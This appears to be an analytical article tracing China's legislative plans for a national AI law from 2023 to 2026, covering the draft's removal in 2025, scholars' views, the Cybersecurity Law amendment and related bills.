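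According to Geopolitechs, the State Council's 2024 plan again listed the draft AI law as a project in preparation. That year, 21 bills were due for submission, according to gov.cn's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), and the AI law was not one of them. The law firm Akin Gump made the same mistake as the newspapers when it told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the cabinet would submit the draft in 2024.

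Akin Gump also described a "Model Law 2.0" that Chinese law institutes and universities published in April 2024. The model law would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. Scholars have kept writing such proposals, including one from Zhejiang University in October 2026. These proposals are easy to mistake for the official draft, which the government has never published.

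| Plan | Released | Bills to submit | AI in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 June 2023 | 17 | 人工智能法草案 (draft AI law), in preparation |
| 2024 | 9 May 2024 | 21 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law", in preparation, according to Geopolitechs |
| 2025 | By 15 May 2025 | 16 | No AI law in the project list |
| 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 14 | No AI law in the project list; the main text has 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 (accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI) |

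The cabinet's preparatory projects tend to move slowly. Of the 34 on the 2023 list, 10 had moved to the submission list by 2025, 13 were still in preparation, and 11 no longer appeared, allowing for changed titles. Some of those 11, such as the bills on national parks and fisheries, had already gone to the legislature, but the AI law had not.

### Why the draft disappeared in 2025

The State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of them about AI. The list ends with the usual catch-all, 党中央、国务院交办的其他立法项目 ("other legislative projects assigned by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council"), so the cabinet could still have worked on an AI law without listing it. The Central Committee approved the plan, according to a summary of the accompanying State Council circular, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). No official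 is reported to have explained why the AI law was missing.

The government may have given up on a general AI law. Slow progress alone does not usually get a bill removed. The Telecommunications Law was in preparation in 2023 and still was in 2025 and 2026, and a dozen other bills from 2023 also kept their places in 2025. The AI law lost its place after only two years, which suggests that someone had doubts about the bill itself.

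Officials may instead have postponed the law while they tried narrower rules. This fits Wang Hongyu's 2024 argument for legislating in stages and the NPC committee's later report of a framework draft. The NPCSC also kept AI in its own 2025 plan.

A bill can also leave the cabinet's list and return. The Pharmacist Law was in preparation in 2023, absent from the 2025 list and back in preparation in 2026, so the government evidently had not abandoned it in 2025.

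The government more likely postponed AI legislation than abandoned it, especially since the cabinet took it up again in 2026. But the government may still have abandoned the draft it listed in 2023. No official has said publicly whether work continued on the Ministry of Science and Technology's framework draft or started again with a different design.

### What "comprehensive legislation" means

In its 2026 plan, the cabinet promises to improve the governance of AI and to speed up 综合性立法, "comprehensive legislation", for its healthy development. It also promises faster work on laws about what AI depends on, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and about its main applications. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, an English translation, places this passage in the preface, outside the lists of bills.

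The cabinet put narrower laws in a separate clause, so the "comprehensive legislation" is probably something broader, most obviously a general AI law. But 立法 ("legislation") can mean one law, several laws or lawmaking in general. The NPCSC's 2024 plan was more specific about finance, where it called for a 综合性法律 ("comprehensive law").

The cabinet's 2026 project list gives little reason to expect an AI bill soon. It names 14 bills the cabinet planned to submit and 28 more it was preparing, but none on AI. The cabinet was willing to name new bills on digital subjects, since it added the Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which had not been on the 2025 list.

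Officials described the work in different terms over the rest of the year:

- On 27 May, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng promised to 加快研究推进 the comprehensive legislation, or "accelerate research on and advance" it, as CCTV News reported. The plan had no word for research. Wu mentioned AI together with the low-altitude economy, another subject on which regulators had been cautious.
- On 23 October, the Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatisation issued a plan that called for advancing 基础性立法, "foundational legislation", on AI, the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online violence. The Beijing News (2026) reported that the commission asked only for more legislative research on driverless vehicles and the low-altitude economy.
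- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, combined the two terms. He promised to accelerate 基础性综合性立法, "foundational and comprehensive legislation", and to build the main framework of a system of AI laws and regulations, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

A July headline in IT Home (2026) went further than any of these statements, announcing that the planning agency would speed up the "Artificial Intelligence Law" (《人工智能法》), the title of a specific statute. The article itself covers the agency's remarks on AI models and risk monitoring but doesn't mention a law.

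The autumn statements are firmer than Wu's in May. The October plan separates AI from the low-altitude economy and groups it with subjects on which lawmaking should advance. This is some progress, though the group also includes the long-delayed Telecommunications Law. Wang's use of "foundational" also suggests that a general statute is more likely, since the narrower laws were again a separate item in his remarks. Neither he nor the October plan is reported to have given a date or named a drafter.

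### Two scholars on the 2026 plans

Two legal scholars discussed the new plans in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* in July 2026. One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said China was legislating field by field first and would make a unified AI law when conditions were ready. His account supports the reading that the 2025 removal was a postponement, though neither scholar was explaining the removal.

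Zhi gave three reasons for this order. Short, targeted rules had already dealt with practical problems. Industries use AI so differently that separate rules can be more precise, while a comprehensive law risks becoming a set of empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would also give the drafters of a national law more experience to draw on.

Asked when a national law would be appropriate, Zhi said lawmakers first had to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work. He did not say how well they had to understand each of these, so he gave no indication of a date. His priorities for the next three to five years did not include a unified law, which hints that he may not have thought one would be appropriate in that period. The priorities he listed were rules on data, algorithms and computing power, stronger legal backing for measures such as algorithm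 registration, clearer liability, and international governance.

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, put more emphasis on an overall framework. He wanted legislation to identify the social values and rights the whole industry must consider, and to settle who makes which decisions and by what procedure. Such a law could be fairly short and leave technical rules to regulators. It would also address part of Zhi's objection, because allocating powers and procedures is more concrete than stating principles. Dai did not say when China should pass the law.

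China Daily's English version of the interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), combines the two men's answers without attributing them, so Dai's framework seems to be part of Zhi's plan to wait.

Zhi, an informed reader of the 2026 plan, did not take "accelerate" to mean that a bill was close. In the interview, he quoted the cabinet's wording and still described a unified law as a later step. But he was speaking as a scholar, four months before Wang Ruomeng's statement.

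### The Cybersecurity Law amendment

The NPCSC's main AI provision so far came from an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that at first had little to do with AI and mainly revised penalties for breaches of cybersecurity duties. The amendment was on the first-review list in 2024 and again in 2025, but lawmakers did not review it until September 2025.

The AI article was added to the draft between the first and second reviews. The NPCSC passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The article was thus added and adopted in less than two months, while the separate AI item remained in the backup paragraph. Readers could not have predicted the addition from the annual plans, which gave only the bill's title.

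Xinhua reported the Legislative Affairs Commission's description of the article as a 框架性规定, a "framework provision". In the version put to lawmakers in October, its main contents were:

- support for basic AI research and for key technologies such as algorithms
- construction of AI infrastructure
- better ethical norms for AI
- stronger monitoring and assessment of safety risks
- new and stronger methods of safety supervision

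The article's stated aim was to promote AI's "healthy development", a phrase that also appears in the legislative plans. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) gives a similar summary in English.

These are tasks for the state. Neither summary includes specific duties for AI companies, rights for users or penalties, so a regulator could hardly fine a developer under this article alone. The amendment's tougher penalties concern other parts of the law.

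The article can still matter indirectly, because regulators can cite it as a basis in national law when they write more detailed rules on ethics or risk assessment. Zhi called the new AI provisions a solid legal basis for making the technology trustworthy and controllable. That fairly describes what the article authorises but overstates what it does by itself. The specific rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and synthetic media are still in departmental regulations, and Zhi himself wanted to move some of their requirements into higher-ranking law.

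AI also stayed on the NPCSC's agenda after the amendment. The Council of Chairpersons revised the 2026 plan more than three months after the article took effect and kept "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" as a backup item. The Council could have removed the item, and keeping it suggests that it did not think one article was enough.

### Automated driving and the international agreement

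The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the NPCSC first reviewed at its session of 25–28 August 2026, could add more detailed provisions. It has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

In 2023 the cabinet's plan listed this bill as in preparation, in the same sentence as the AI law. By 2025 it was on the submission list, with the Ministry of Public Security as drafter. It missed that year's target, stayed on the list for 2026 and reached lawmakers in August. The revision was not on the agenda in November, so it had not yet had its second review. Until the revision passes, the chapter has no legal force and its contents can change.

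The chapter is also an example of the field-by-field approach that Zhi described. Lawmakers can decide how to treat automated vehicles on the road without first agreeing on rules for AI as a whole. The October plan from the Party's cybersecurity commission still called for more research on driverless-vehicle legislation, which suggests that more rules may follow even on this subject.

On 6 November 2026, the NPCSC ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed in 2025. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the vote alongside several new laws. The State Council had submitted the agreement, and the NPCSC considered and approved it in a single session.

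The NPCSC ratifies treaties and makes domestic laws under separate powers. The vote approved China's participation in an international organisation and did not create a Chinese AI statute. The State Council's request was a 议案, the term that led to the mistaken reports of June 2025. This 议案 was actually before the NPCSC, but it concerned a treaty.

### No AI bill by December 2026

The NPCSC met six times between February and November 2026, with no AI bill reported from any session. The first was an emergency session on 4 February. NPC Observer, in its *NPC Calendar* (2026), expected the second, in late February, to deal mostly with preparations for the full NPC in March. A third followed on 27–30 April, according to a headline carried with National Business Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议8月25日至28日在北京举行* (2026).

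The fourth session, on 23–26 June, took up the Finance Law and central bank reform, according to the title of NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). When Legal Daily asked Zhi in early July about the latest progress on AI legislation, he named only the two annual plans. He would presumably have mentioned an AI bill if lawmakers had received one in the first half of the year.

The full agendas for the last two sessions list no new bill devoted to AI. According to Xinhua, the new bills in August were a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and a law against cross-border corruption. In November they were changes to the laws on criminal procedure, renewable energy and tax collection, and a package amending 15 other laws. The Finance Law also returned for further review. The only item with AI in its title on Xinhua's list of the proposed November agenda is the international agreement.

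The cabinet has not reported sending an AI bill either. In September, Vice Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng said his ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects that year. *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (Qi, 2026) names the Finance Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law as important bills that had gone to the NPCSC. Li was giving examples, so AI's absence from them would prove little without the session agendas. In November, however, Caixin wrote that China still had no unified national law devoted to AI, and Wang Ruomeng was still promising to speed up the work.

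By 5 December, the Council of Chairpersons had not announced an agenda for the last regular session of 2026, which is normal for the time of year. In 2025 the council met on 15 December to schedule a session that began a week later, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules session for December* (2025).
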